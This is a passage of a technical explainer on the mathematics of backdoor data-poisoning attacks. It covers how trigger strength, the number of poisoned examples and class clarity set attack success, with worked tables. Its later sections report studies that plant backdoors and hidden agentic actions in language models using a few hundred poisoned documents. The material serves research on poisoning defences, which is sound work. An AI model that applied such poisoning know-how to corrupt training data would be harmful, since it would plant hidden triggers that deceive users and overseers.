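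- attack success rate = Φ((α_test·h_v − h_μ) / σ)

Training minimises the average squared difference between score and label, plus a penalty λ on large weights. A poisoned training image has an average score of αh_v − h_μ, but its label is 1. Let r be the shortfall, 1 − (αh_v − h_μ). With squared loss, an image's pull on the weights is proportional to its shortfall. At the minimum, the pulls balance the penalty and the cost of the noise, which gives two equations:

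- h_v = τg_vv · p · α · r
- h_μ = τg_μμ · [(1 − p)(1 − h_μ) − p·r]

The first equation contains only the poisoned images, because clean images have no trigger. In the second, clean images pull the classifier towards the true class difference, and falsely labelled images pull it the other way. The number τ, between 0 and 1, corrects for the limited size of the training set. The constants are g_vv = vᵀ(λI + τΣ)⁻¹v and g_μμ, the same expression with μ in place of v, where I is the identity matrix. Each constant is large when images vary little in its direction. If the penalty is negligible, τg_μμ equals S², and for a trigger along one of the principal directions of the data, τg_vv equals 1 divided by the variance in that direction.

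Solving the equations gives the trigger alignment as a function of training strength:

- h_v(α) = A_vα / (B + Cα²)
- A_v = p·τg_vv · (1 + 2(1 − p)τg_μμ)
- B = 1 + τg_μμ
- C = p·τg_vv · (1 + (1 − p)τg_μμ)

When the trigger is weak, B dominates the denominator and h_v grows in proportion to α. When it is strong, Cα² dominates and h_v shrinks in proportion to 1/α. The derivative of h_v has the same sign as B − Cα², so h_v has a single peak, at α*² = B/C.

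### Why a very strong trigger teaches the model little

This example sets τg_μμ = τg_vv = 1. If the penalty is negligible, the class signal is then 1 and trigger strength is measured in standard deviations. With p = 5%, B is 2 and C is 0.05 × 1.95 = 0.0975, so the peak is at √20.5, or about 4.5. With p = 1%, C is 0.0199 and the peak is at about 10. The table shows the solution for p = 5%.

| Training strength α | Shortfall r | Trigger alignment h_v | Class alignment h_μ |
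|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.45 | 0 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 1.38 | 0.069 | 0.452 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 0.121 | 0.456 |
| 4.5 | 0.73 | 0.164 | 0.468 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.123 | 0.481 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.071 | 0.485 |

When the training trigger has strength 20, a trigger alignment of only 0.071 adds 20 × 0.071 = 1.4 to the score of a poisoned image. This outweighs the class features and brings the score close to 1. The shortfall almost disappears, so training stops increasing the alignment. If the attacker uses a test trigger of strength 4.5, the same alignment adds only 0.32. The class features subtract 0.485, so a typical triggered image keeps its true class.

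Flynn and colleagues prove that the trigger alignment also peaks and then falls towards zero for a broad group of loss functions besides squared loss. The group includes logistic loss, the usual choice for a linear classifier, for which the alignment falls at least as fast as (log α)/α. As with squared loss, the alignment falls because an image that the model already classifies correctly by a wide margin has almost no effect on the weights. With unlimited data, training with an extremely strong trigger produces the same classifier as deleting the poisoned images.

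### Why clean accuracy rises

At zero strength, the poisoned images are ordinary images of class −1 with the wrong label, and they pull the classifier away from the true class difference. As the trigger strength α grows, the trigger accounts for more of the false labels, and this pull weakens. In the example, h_μ rises from 0.450 towards 0.487, its value without the poisoned images.

That alone doesn't improve accuracy much, because multiplying all of a linear classifier's weights by the same number leaves its predictions unchanged. With unlimited data, clean accuracy in the example stays between about 83% and 84% at every training strength. A larger h_μ helps when training images are limited, because the classifier then also learns random weights unrelated to the class or the trigger, and h_μ becomes larger relative to this noise. The size of the noise depends on the ratio of input dimensions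 to training images.

For two CIFAR-10 classes, the ratio of pixel values to training images is about 0.32 (3,072 to 9,600). Flynn and colleagues calculate that the random weights cause about 20% of the variance in the classifier's scores, while the part of the weights aligned with the trigger causes less than 0.5%. An analysis that assumed far more images than pixel values would miss the rise in clean accuracy.

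### Low-variance directions again

The formula for h_v leads to the same conclusion about direction as Wang's bounds. At any fixed α, the trigger alignment increases with g_vv, which is largest in the direction with the least variance. In the example with p = 5%, a training trigger of strength 2 gives an alignment of 0.121, and halving the standard deviation along the trigger would raise it to 0.326. Weight in a low-variance direction has little downside for the classifier, because it barely disturbs the scores of clean images. The strength at the peak is also proportional to the standard deviation, so it is lower for a trigger in a low-variance direction.

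In simulations with 300 dimensions and 5,000 training points, the measured alignments matched the formula. They fell as the variance along the trigger increased.

The mathematics of all three papers agrees, although the text of *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* appears to contradict the other two. It describes triggers in high-variance directions as easier for the attacker, but the paper's own formula makes the required strength proportional to 1/√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), which is smallest where the variance is smallest.

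### Tests on airplanes and automobiles

Flynn and colleagues tested these predictions on the airplanes and automobiles in CIFAR-10. They added a 2-by-2-pixel patch to airplanes in the training set and relabelled those images as automobiles, poisoning 5% of the whole training set. They varied the trigger's strength from 0 to 1.5 in training and kept it at 0.5 in testing. Strength is the length of the whole trigger vector, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A strength of 0.5 therefore raises each of the patch's 12 colour values by about 37 on the 0 to 255 scale.

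With logistic regression, a linear classifier, clean accuracy rose steadily with training strength, while attack success on new airplanes peaked and then fell. Repeating the experiment on artificial data drawn from a Gaussian mixture with the same means and covariance as the photographs gave very similar results. This suggests that the Gaussian model captures the properties of the data that affect a linear classifier, even though real photographs don't follow a Gaussian mixture.

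The theory doesn't cover deep networks, so the test on a ResNet-18 is more informative. Averaged over 25 runs, it showed the same rise in clean accuracy and the same peak in attack success. A separate test, with the strength at 0.5 in both training and testing, used 20 principal directions of the data as triggers, and the attack worked best in those with low variance. Unlike Wang's two-dimensional simulation, this test compares many directions in real images. The evidence still comes from one pair of classes and one type of network, and attack success might peak at a different strength or less sharply in a network trained on ten classes.

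### Why the two results don't conflict

When the test trigger is the same as the training trigger, its average contribution to the score is α·h_v(α), or A_vα² / (B + Cα²). This always rises with α and levels off at A_v/C. It rises even when the weight on the trigger falls, because the test trigger grows faster than the weight shrinks. The next table uses the earlier example, with p = 5%, a class signal of 1 and unlimited data, and counts only images of the source class.

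| Training strength | Attack success, test strength fixed at 4.5 | Attack success, test strength same as training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 20% |
| 2 | 58% | 33% |
| 4.5 | 71% | 71% |
| 10 | 56% | 94% |
| 20 | 37% | 97% |

The middle column has the peak that Flynn and colleagues found, and the last column has the steady rise that Wang and colleagues predict. Even with matched triggers, a linear model's success rate doesn't reach 100%, because some images resemble their true class so strongly that the trigger can't outweigh their features at any strength. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* gives the maximum as Φ((1 + S²)/S) when very little of the data is poisoned, which is 97.7% for S = 1.

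A more flexible classifier should show a similar pattern. An ideal one would place its boundary somewhere near the midpoint between the clean source images and the poisoned ones. If the training trigger is more than about twice as strong as the test trigger, triggered test images mostly fall on the clean side. This may be why the ResNet-18 also showed a peak.

Varying only the test trigger leaves the weights unchanged, so in a linear model a stronger test trigger always raises the score for the target class. This agrees with the experiment by Li, Zhai and colleagues, in which dimming the learned square at test time lowered attack success and brightening it did not.

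## How many poisoned images does it take?

An attacker who can poison only a few images can compensate with a stronger trigger, as long as the same trigger appears in training and testing. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, by Issam Seddik and Mohamed El Amine Seddik, calculates exactly how much stronger the trigger must be for a very small model. If training adjusts only the model's final readout, an attacker who poisons 100 times fewer images needs a trigger 10 times as strong. If training also adapts the model's internal features to the data, a trigger about 3.2 times as strong is enough.

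### A classifier with one adjustable feature

Seddik and Seddik again use a dirty-label attack on the Gaussian mixture, with unlimited data. Here p is the share of the source class that is poisoned. That class makes up half of the data, so p = 1% means that 0.5% of the training set carries the trigger. Attack success is measured only on images of the source class. The trigger is perpendicular to the difference between the classes when each direction is measured in standard deviations. Otherwise, even a classifier trained on clean data would respond to it.

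The classifier is a single quadratic neuron, which gives each image a score:

- score = wᵀx + (β/2)(uᵀx)² + c

A positive score means the classifier predicts the target class. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier, and c is a constant. The middle term squares how far the image lies along a direction u. Training chooses w, β and c to minimise the average squared difference between the score and the label, which is +1 for the target class and −1 for the source class.

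The fixed-feature version has no squared term. This fairly represents a network that keeps its random starting features, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to the trigger and so can't detect it. In the learned-feature version, u is the direction that responds most strongly to the trigger.

### Where the two exponents come from

Let A = αT be the trigger's length in standard deviations, where T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v). On clean data, an image's position along the trigger direction is no guide to its class, so training gives that direction no linear weight and sets β to zero. Poisoned images change this, because each has a shortfall between its score and its new label. When poison is rare, a feature gains weight in proportion to p, to the shortfall, and to the feature's value on the poisoned images. A triggered test image then multiplies that weight by the same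 value again:

- linear feature: value A, weight proportional to pA, contribution to the score proportional to pA²
- squared feature: value about A², weight proportional to pA², contribution to the score proportional to pA⁴

In the linear classifier, the poison works only by shifting the average position of the images labelled as the target class. In the quadratic neuron, the poison also creates a trigger detector, since β would be zero without it. To keep the success rate constant, the attacker must keep pα² fixed in the linear case and pα⁴ fixed in the quadratic one. The required strength α therefore scales as p^(−1/2) with fixed features and p^(−1/4) with learned features.

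For example, take a class signal of S = 1, p = 1%, and a trigger five standard deviations long. The exact formulas give these contributions to the average score of a triggered source image:

| | Fixed features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Class features | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Linear response to the trigger | +0.17 | +0.07 |
| Trigger detector | none | +0.79 |
| Constant | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| Average score | −0.32 | +0.33 |
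| Attack success rate | 26% | 73% |

When poison is rare, the detector contributes more than the linear response only if A is above about 1.4. It also makes the required number of poisoned images rise faster as the trigger gets fainter. Halving the trigger's strength multiplies that number by 4 with fixed features and by 16 with learned ones.

For rare poison and strong triggers, the success rates simplify to:

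- fixed features: Φ(−S + R × e / (e + 2)), where e = pα²T²
- learned features: Φ(−S + R × e′ / (e′ + 4)), where e′ = pα⁴T⁴

R stands for (1 + 2S²)/S in both. The two rates start at Φ(−S), the classifier's normal error rate on the source class, and rise to the same ceiling of Φ((1 + S²)/S). Learned features therefore let a weaker trigger reach the same success rate without raising the maximum, and this advantage grows as poison becomes rarer. For 90% success at S = 1, the fixed-feature classifier needs a trigger about 7.5 times as strong as the learned-feature one when p is 0.1%, and about 13 times as strong when p is 0.01%.

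Neither version loses much clean accuracy. The poison moves the boundary between the classes slightly, which raises accuracy on one class about as much as it lowers accuracy on the other. For a given trigger, the net change is proportional to p², so a user who measures only overall accuracy is unlikely to notice it.

### How much depends on the idealised neuron

Seddik and Seddik assumed that u points in the best direction, but they also tested whether training would find that direction. With S = 1.5 and 10% of the source class poisoned, they trained every parameter, including u. The learned direction's overlap with the trigger was 95% of the maximum for a trigger four standard deviations long and 64% for one sixteen standard deviations long. The detector matters more than the linear response once the overlap exceeds roughly p^(1/4) of its maximum, which is 32% for p = 1% and 10% for p =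 0.01%. A random direction in the space of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values would typically have an overlap of about 2%.

The exponent of 1/4 is less certain because it comes from squaring the feature. By the same reasoning, a neuron that cubed the feature would give 1/6. We can't use Li and Liu's cube law to decide between these exponents, because it concerns how fast a network learns the trigger. Real networks use other functions and many layers, so we can expect learned features to reduce the number of poisoned images an attack needs, but not necessarily by the amount this model predicts.

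### Tests on fitted data and trained networks

Seddik and Seddik tested the scaling on three pairs of classes: 3s and 8s from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST (a set of small clothing pictures), and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. For each pair, they estimated the class means and covariance from the images, then drew 10,000 training points from a Gaussian mixture with those values. Many of the markers on their graphs therefore represent artificial points, not photographs. With p between 1% and 36%, they searched for the trigger strength that gave 60% or 90% success. The required strength scaled with exponents of about −1/2 for fixed features and −1/4 for learned ones, as predicted. This confirms the formulas on finite samples with realistic covariances, but it can't show whether real images behave the same way.

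The paper's trigger pointed in the direction in which the images vary most. According to the paper's formula, though not its text, a trigger in this direction requires the most poisoned images.

The paper also reports success rates at fixed strengths. These are the results for p = 1%:

| Data | Clean accuracy, fixed / learned | Success at α = 1, fixed / learned | Success at α = 5, fixed / learned |
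|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 93% / 93% | 8% / 8% | 33% / 70% |
| MNIST | 85% / 97% | 15% / 97% | 59% / 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94% / 97% | 7% / 95% | 25% / 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66% / 71% | 33% / 53% | 42% / 99% |

The contrast is most striking on MNIST at α = 1, where the trigger succeeds 97% of the time with learned features and 15% with fixed ones. The 15% is the fixed-feature classifier's normal error rate, so the trigger had no visible effect on that classifier. But the scaling laws probably don't explain the 97%. In the theory, the two versions have almost the same clean accuracy, because a curved boundary can't beat the best straight one when both classes are Gaussian clouds of the same shape. On MNIST, their clean accuracies differ by 12 percentage points. The fixed-feature results for stronger triggers also suggest that α = 1 is only two or three standard deviations on MNIST, and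 at that length the formula for learned features predicts a success rate well below 50%. The synthetic data fits the theory better, because the two versions do equally well against the weak trigger and differ more as the trigger gets stronger.

In another experiment, Seddik and Seddik trained the same neural network in both regimes on synthetic data and on all three image sets. At every poison fraction they tried, a weaker trigger was enough when the network's features could adapt. This result extends the main comparison beyond a single neuron, but it is weaker evidence for the exponents because the paper doesn't describe the network's architecture or report fitted exponents for it.

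### Do clearer classes make the attack harder?

It seems natural that a trigger would need more help to override class features that are easy to recognise. In this model, that is mostly wrong for dirty-label attacks. If the attacker wants a success rate of a, the fixed-feature formula gives the required trigger energy e = pα²T² as:

- e = 2κ / (1 − κ), where κ = S(S + Φ⁻¹(a)) / (1 + 2S²)

Φ⁻¹(a) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share a below it, which is 1.28 for 90%. Putting several values of S into the formula gives:

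| Class signal S | Clean accuracy | Energy e for 90% success | Poisoned images needed, relative to S = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 2.9 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 84% | 6.4 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 88% | 6.6 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 98% | 5.4 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 4.2 | 0.66 |

The last column assumes that the trigger and the size of the training set stay the same. It applies to learned features too, because e′ is always twice e for the same target. If the attacker instead kept the number of poisoned images the same, going from S = 1 to S = 3 would allow a trigger about 19% weaker with fixed features and 10% weaker with learned ones.

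Clear classes start further from the attacker's goal. A clean classifier gives source images an average score of −0.9 at S = 3, compared with −0.5 at S = 1. But a poisoned image then has a shortfall of 1.9 instead of 1.5, so it changes the weights more. The scores of source images also spread less, with a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 0.5, so the trigger doesn't have to raise the average as far above zero for 90% of them to score above zero. These two effects slightly outweigh the worse starting point.

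The pattern reverses below S = 1.2. The attack needs few poisoned images at S = 0.5 because the classifier already gets 31% of source images wrong without a trigger. The argument requires false labels, because an image that keeps its true label has a smaller shortfall when its class is clearer.

### A share of the data or a fixed number?

Under the scaling laws, an attacker using a given trigger must poison the same share of images whatever the size of the training set. If the training set grows 20-fold, the attacker needs 20 times as many poisoned images. To succeed with the original number of poisoned images, the attacker would need a trigger 4.5 times as strong with fixed features, or 2.1 times as strong with learned ones.

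Language models don't seem to follow this rule. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and an amount of text proportional to their size. Some of the documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the backdoor counted as working if the finished model produced gibberish after the phrase. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

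Seddik and Seddik offer their p^(−1/4) law as the theoretical counterpart of this result. It reduces the mismatch, since a rarer poison requires less additional trigger strength than a linear model would suggest. But Souly and colleagues didn't strengthen the trigger as the training sets grew. If the trigger had already been strong enough at every size, the 100 documents should have worked in the smallest models, where their share of the training data was almost nine times the share that was enough in the largest. They didn't, so the number of documents seems to matter in its own right.

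The time available for training may explain this better. In Li and Liu's analysis, the number of steps needed to learn a trigger is proportional to n/n_po, the size of the training set divided by the number of poisoned examples. If each step uses the same number of examples, the number of steps in one pass through the data is proportional to n, so n cancels and whether the model learns the trigger in one pass depends only on n_po. Seddik and Seddik's model doesn't include training time because it describes the weights after training has converged. Souly and colleagues also suspect that the number of training steps containing poison matters. When they put many poisoned examples in each training step of a partly trained model, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total.

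Image models provide some similar evidence. In Li and Liu's digit experiments, the number of poisoned images needed barely changed with the size of the training set, except in the smallest set. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) worked at a larger scale with models that learn to match images to captions. They added a small patch to some images and gave them captions describing the attacker's chosen class. With 300 such images, the backdoor was equally strong whether the training set had 50,000 images or 3 million. With 75, it stayed strong until the training set reached about a million images and then weakened, so a fixed number is not always enough. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) had already found that an attack's success can depend strongly on the size of the data set even when the poisoned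 percentage stays the same. They concluded that percentages are a poor basis for comparing attacks, though they mainly tested attacks meant to leave the images correctly labeled.

The number also depends on what the backdoor has to do. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that planted hidden actions in a language model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,500 poisoned documents produced a harder behaviour on only 1.4% of prompts after the model's later training. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to a simple behaviour, and there is no reason to expect the same number for an image classifier.

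More clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small MNIST classifier on 500 digits from 0 to 4 that had a white corner patch and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. The patch almost always made the classifier label new digits from 0 to 4 as 7s, but it did so for only 9.8% of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. Adding 9,000 clean, correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 raised that figure to 60.5%, while adding the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%. Without clean digits from 0 to 4, their shapes predict the label 7 just as well as the patch does. The clean digits pair those shapes with their correct labels, so the patch becomes the better predictor.

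Clarke and colleagues capture this in a regression model with a penalty on large weights. The strength of the backdoor, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

- L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones apart from the trigger. The constants a and c represent the penalty's resistance to using the shared content and the trigger, and c is much larger. With the values they chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 0.03 on their own and almost 0.77 with plenty of closely matching clean data. As clean data increases, L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share.

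## When does success on poisoned training images carry over to other classes?

In a dirty-label attack, success on the poisoned training images usually carries over to new ones, and *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) uses this kind of argument in restating Manoj and Blum's result. For clean-label attacks, where no dog image with the trigger appears in training, Yu and colleagues prove that low training loss can still be enough if three conditions hold. Two of them concern the trigger and a cleanly trained network, while the other concerns the poisoned network itself and comes close to assuming the theorem's conclusion.

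### The three conditions

The theorem (Theorem 4.5 in the paper) compares F, a network trained on the poisoned images, with G, a network of the same size trained on clean ones. Write F_t(x) and G_t(x) for the probabilities they give to the target class t on image x. The learned difference Δ(x) = F_t(x) − G_t(x) is the change that poisoning made to the network's confidence in the target class. The trigger may vary from image to image, so write v(x) for the pattern that the attacker adds to x, which makes the triggered image T(x) = x + v(x). The conditions are:

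- c1: over images of the target class, the average of G_t(T(x)) is at most ε.
- c2: for every set A of patterns, Pr[ v(x) is in A, given y ≠ t ] ≤ λ × Pr[ v(x) is in A, given y = t ].
- c3: over images of all classes, the average of |Δ(v(x)) − Δ(T(x))| is at most τ.

Suppose again that the target class is "airplane". Under c1, the trigger stops a clean network from recognising airplanes. Under c2, any pattern the attacker puts on dogs and ships must also appear on airplanes at least 1/λ times as often. If every image gets the same pattern, λ is 1.

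Condition c3 involves running both networks on an image of the trigger alone on a black background. It requires that poisoning changed the network's response to this image about as much as it changed its response to the same trigger on a photograph.

### The bound

Let the failure rate be the share of triggered test images, counting those of the target class, that F does not assign to the target class. As before, p is the poisoned share of the whole training set and n_po is the number of poisoned images. Let η be the target class's share of all images, which is 10% in CIFAR-10. Then, with probability of about 1 − δ:

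- failure rate ≤ 2λ × ( 2L/p + C + √(ln(2/δ)/n_po) + ε + τ/η ) + 2τ

The constants come from the proof in the paper's appendix. The formula in the main text doesn't show them, leaves out the division of τ by η, and mistakenly extends the square root over ε and τ. The published bound also adds 2(λ − 1)η, but a slightly more careful version of the same argument avoids this term.

L is the average cross-entropy loss over the whole poisoned training set. The loss on a single image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that F gives to the image's label. Dividing by p allows for the worst case, in which all the loss comes from the poisoned images. If 500 of 50,000 images carry the trigger and L is 0.001, the poisoned images could have an average loss of 0.1, and this term would add 40 percentage points to the bound.

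Peinemann and colleagues object to this division by p, as they do to the one in Wang and colleagues' bound, because it makes the bound very weak for a single poisoned image. The proof needs only the loss on the poisoned images, so anyone who can measure that loss directly can use it in place of L/p. The bound would still be very weak for a single image, because the square-root term would be about 1.9 at 95% confidence. That term allows for an unrepresentative choice of poisoned images, and it adds 17 percentage points when there are 500 of them.

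C allows for memorisation. It is twice the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well networks of a given size can match random yes-or-no labels, here on n_po/2 images. If the size of the network and its weights stay bounded, C approaches zero as the training set grows. But modern image classifiers can easily match any such labels on 250 images, which makes C equal to 1, and this term alone then raises the bound to 200%. The theorem therefore gives no useful numerical guarantee for these classifiers, and is mainly useful for showing what transfer to other classes depends on.

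### From airplanes to every class

The proof compares a triggered airplane with the trigger alone, and then the trigger alone with a triggered dog, rather than comparing the airplane and the dog directly. For example, suppose every image gets the same trigger, F gives triggered airplanes an average probability of 0.98 of being airplanes, ε = 0.05, and τ = 0.002.

1. Triggered airplanes: the attacker chooses which airplanes to poison at random, so good results on them carry over to new airplanes with the trigger. The clean network G gives these images an average of at most 0.05 for "airplane", so the average of Δ is at least 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93.
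2. The trigger alone: c3 limits the average change in Δ when we take the photograph away. The limit is τ over all images, but airplanes are only a tenth of them, so the change among airplanes could be as large as τ/η = 0.02. Δ on the trigger alone is therefore at least 0.91.
3. The trigger across all classes: by c2, the patterns on other classes are ones that also appear on airplanes. The average of 1 − Δ, which is at most 0.09 for airplanes, can be at most λ times as large for the other classes. Here λ is 1, so the figure stays at 0.91. With λ = 2, it could fall to 0.82.
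4. Triggered images of every class: using c3 again to put the photographs back lowers the average by at most 0.002, to 0.908.

F_t is the sum of Δ and G_t, so it is at least as large as Δ. The average probability F gives to airplane, over triggered images of all classes, is therefore at least 0.908. Whenever F picks a different class, the probability of airplane is at most one half, so it falls short of 1 by at least one half. The failure rate is therefore at most twice the average shortfall, or 2 × 0.092 = 18.4%.

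### Why the argument needs all three

The plain corner square shows why c1 matters. A clean network still recognises an airplane with nine altered pixels, so F could ignore the square and behave exactly like G. F would then fit every poisoned image, and Δ would be zero everywhere, which satisfies c3. λ is 1 because the square is the same on every image. But ε is close to 1, so the bound is useless. This fits the experiments by Turner and colleagues, in which a pattern on correctly labelled images usually failed unless they also altered the images in other ways.

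If the trigger does hide the airplane from a clean network, a network being trained can't ignore the trigger and still fit the poisoned images. A network identical to G would get the poisoned airplanes wrong and have a high training loss. Yu and colleagues describe this as making the poisoned images a separate task, where what the network has learned from clean airplanes helps little.

Condition c2 rules out a trigger that takes one form on airplanes and another on dogs, because training would then teach the network about a pattern that never appears on the dogs. As written, the condition is very strict. If the attacker calculates a slightly different pattern for each image, the exact patterns on dogs may never appear on airplanes, and then no finite λ satisfies the condition, even if the patterns look alike. The proof only requires Δ to have a similar average on the two groups of patterns,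 so a weaker condition might be enough.

To see what c3 excludes, consider a network that learns to answer "airplane" when it sees both the trigger and some faint remains of an airplane, such as a wing edge. Suppose the trigger is the same on every image and hides airplanes from the clean network. The poisoned network fits all its training images, but it still classifies a triggered dog as a dog. Δ is about 1 on triggered airplanes and about 0 on other triggered images. If its value on the trigger alone is d, the average difference in c3 is

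- 0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9 × d = 0.1 + 0.8d

This is at least 0.1 for any d between 0 and 1. Even a τ of 0.1 gives 1 when divided by η, so the bound again allows complete failure. The division matters because the trigger appeared only on airplanes during training, so a response that is unusual among all images may be typical of airplanes.

### Clean accuracy needs no conditions on the trigger

Yu and colleagues also prove a companion bound for the error on clean images (Theorem 4.1). Let a be the poisoned share of the target class, which is p/η. For a network with width W and depth D and a task with m classes:

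- clean error ≤ (4 − 2a)/(1 − a) × training error + terms of order √(mW²D² / (n(1 − a)²)) and √(ln(2/δ) / (n(1 − a)))

The proof is simpler because the training set still contains ordinary images of every class. Removing a random tenth of the airplanes leaves a representative sample, and the other classes don't change. The trigger affects the bound only through the training error, which could rise if, for instance, the poisoned airplanes looked just like clean ships.

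The multiplier is 4.2 when the attacker poisons 10% of the class and 12 at 80%. It would be 4 even with no poison, because the proof counts the whole training error once for the target class and again for the other classes, and doubles it each time. As with the other bound, the size term is far too large to be useful in practice. For ten classes, 50,000 images and a network 512 units wide and 18 layers deep, it is about 130 before including the unstated constant, but an error rate can't exceed 1.

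In practice, poisoning does much less damage. Yu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with nine different triggers, including random noise and faint traces of images from other classes. Clean accuracy was 90–92% with 1,000 of the 5,000 target-class images poisoned, and 88–90% with 4,000 poisoned. Accuracy on the target class alone fell a little further, to 87–89%. They attribute the small loss to their limits on trigger size.

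### How a shortcut can lead to c3

An attacker can check c1 and c2 using only the trigger and a clean network, but c3 also depends on F. Yu and colleagues therefore look for a property of the trigger that would make c3 hold. They assume that before the attacker adds the trigger, no linear rule can separate the training images chosen for poisoning from the rest of the training set. The trigger is a shortcut if a linear rule can separate the two groups once the chosen images carry it.

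The argument is easiest to follow if Δ is linear, so that Δ(x) = w·x for some unit vector w, and every image gets the same trigger v. Suppose F gives a probability above 1 − ε to the label of every image in the poisoned set, G does the same on the clean set, and G gives less than ε to the true class of any triggered image. Then Δ is at least 1 − 2ε on the poisoned airplanes and at most 2ε on the unpoisoned training images.

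Without the trigger, w can't separate the chosen airplanes from the other images, so at least one of those airplanes must have had a Δ of 2ε or less. Adding the trigger raised its Δ to at least 1 − 2ε, so the trigger's own contribution, w·v, must be at least 1 − 4ε. A linear function adds the same amount for v to any image, so a dog gets the same increase as an airplane. The trigger alone also has a Δ of at least 1 − 4ε. If the triggers on different images are up to a distance k apart, the guaranteed increase is smaller by k.

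Proposition 4.10 extends this reasoning to other functions. It assumes that Δ belongs to a family with a property called simple feature recognition, which means that functions in the family respond to a shortcut in roughly this way. For identical triggers and the most favourable such family, the formula gives a τ of at most 12ε, plus terms that shrink as the training set grows. The table omits those terms and shows how much this τ adds to the bound on the failure rate.

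| ε | Guaranteed τ | Added failure rate, ten classes | Added failure rate, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 | 264 points | 72 points |
| 0.1% | 0.012 | 26 points | 7 points |
| 0.01% | 0.0012 | 2.6 points | 0.7 points |

With ten equally common classes, ε must be well below 0.1% for the result to be useful. This ε is also harder to achieve than the one in c1, which is only an average over the target class. Here the trigger must hide the true class of every image in all ten classes from every clean network under consideration.

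A more basic problem is that being a shortcut guarantees only that a simple rule for detecting the trigger exists, not that the network will learn it. The network that requires both a trigger and a wing edge can fit the same training set, even if the trigger is a perfect shortcut. The proposition's assumption about Δ rules out such a network.

Yu and colleagues prove that assumption for linear functions without a constant term, and for increasing functions, with slope between some a and 1, of a single linear function. The guarantee is much weaker for the second group. If a is 0.9, the guaranteed τ is at least 0.2, which is too large to be useful with ten classes. The difference between the outputs of two deep networks doesn't generally have either form, so the proposition covers some networks that fit the data well, but not every network that training might find.

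### Does c3 assume the answer?

When every image gets the same trigger, Δ(v) is a single number. Condition c3 then requires Δ to be close to that number on nearly all triggered images, whether they show airplanes or dogs. Fitting the poisoned airplanes makes that number close to 1. Assuming c3 therefore means assuming most of the conclusion, and the main thing left to prove is that the results on the poisoned airplanes hold for new airplanes.

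The reverse is almost true. Suppose the attack succeeds with high confidence on every class, and the clean network gives triggered images almost no chance of being airplanes. Then Δ is close to 1 on all these images, and c3 requires only that Δ also be close to 1 on the trigger alone. Anyone who has F and can test c3 could measure the attack success rate instead.

The condition still separates whether a network has learned the trigger from whether the trigger can override a photograph. Yu and colleagues tested this distinction by showing poisoned networks the trigger on a black background. They had poisoned 1% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set, changing each pixel value by no more than a fixed limit on the scale from 0 to 255. The attack success rates below include target-class images.

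| Network | Largest pixel change | Trigger alone classified as target | Attack success on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 92% | 33% |
| VGG16 | 8 | 95% | 48% |
| ResNet-18 | 16 | 100% | 93% |
| VGG16 | 16 | 100% | 91% |

With the weaker trigger, both networks nearly always classified the pattern alone as the target class, but when the pattern was on a photograph, the photograph's own features usually determined the classification. c3 excludes this kind of gap. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Yu and colleagues don't report how a clean network classifies the same nearly blank pictures. Their target class was "airplane", and a clean network might already associate a plain background with sky. The weaker trigger did slightly better on a plain grey background, with 98% for both networks.

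The theorem also doesn't account for how training works. It applies to any network of the given size that meets the conditions, including one that no ordinary training run would produce. This makes it very general, but it means that only c3 separates the network that uses the trigger everywhere from the one that also needs a wing edge. Yu and colleagues expect real training to favour the simpler rule, citing earlier research in which networks learned simple features first. They list the missing account of training as a limitation, along with the complexity of the conditions. In their experiments on different triggers, they estimate c3 indirectly by measuring how easily a small network can tell triggered images from clean ones.

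### Later attempts to use or avoid the conditions

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the theorem with all three conditions unchanged. It studies training sets enlarged with generated images, where existing clean-label attacks tend to work less well. Across six data sets, with 20% of the target class poisoned, the average success rate of the COMBAT attack fell from 22.7% to 7.9% when it used generated images. The paper's definition of this rate does not exclude target-class images.

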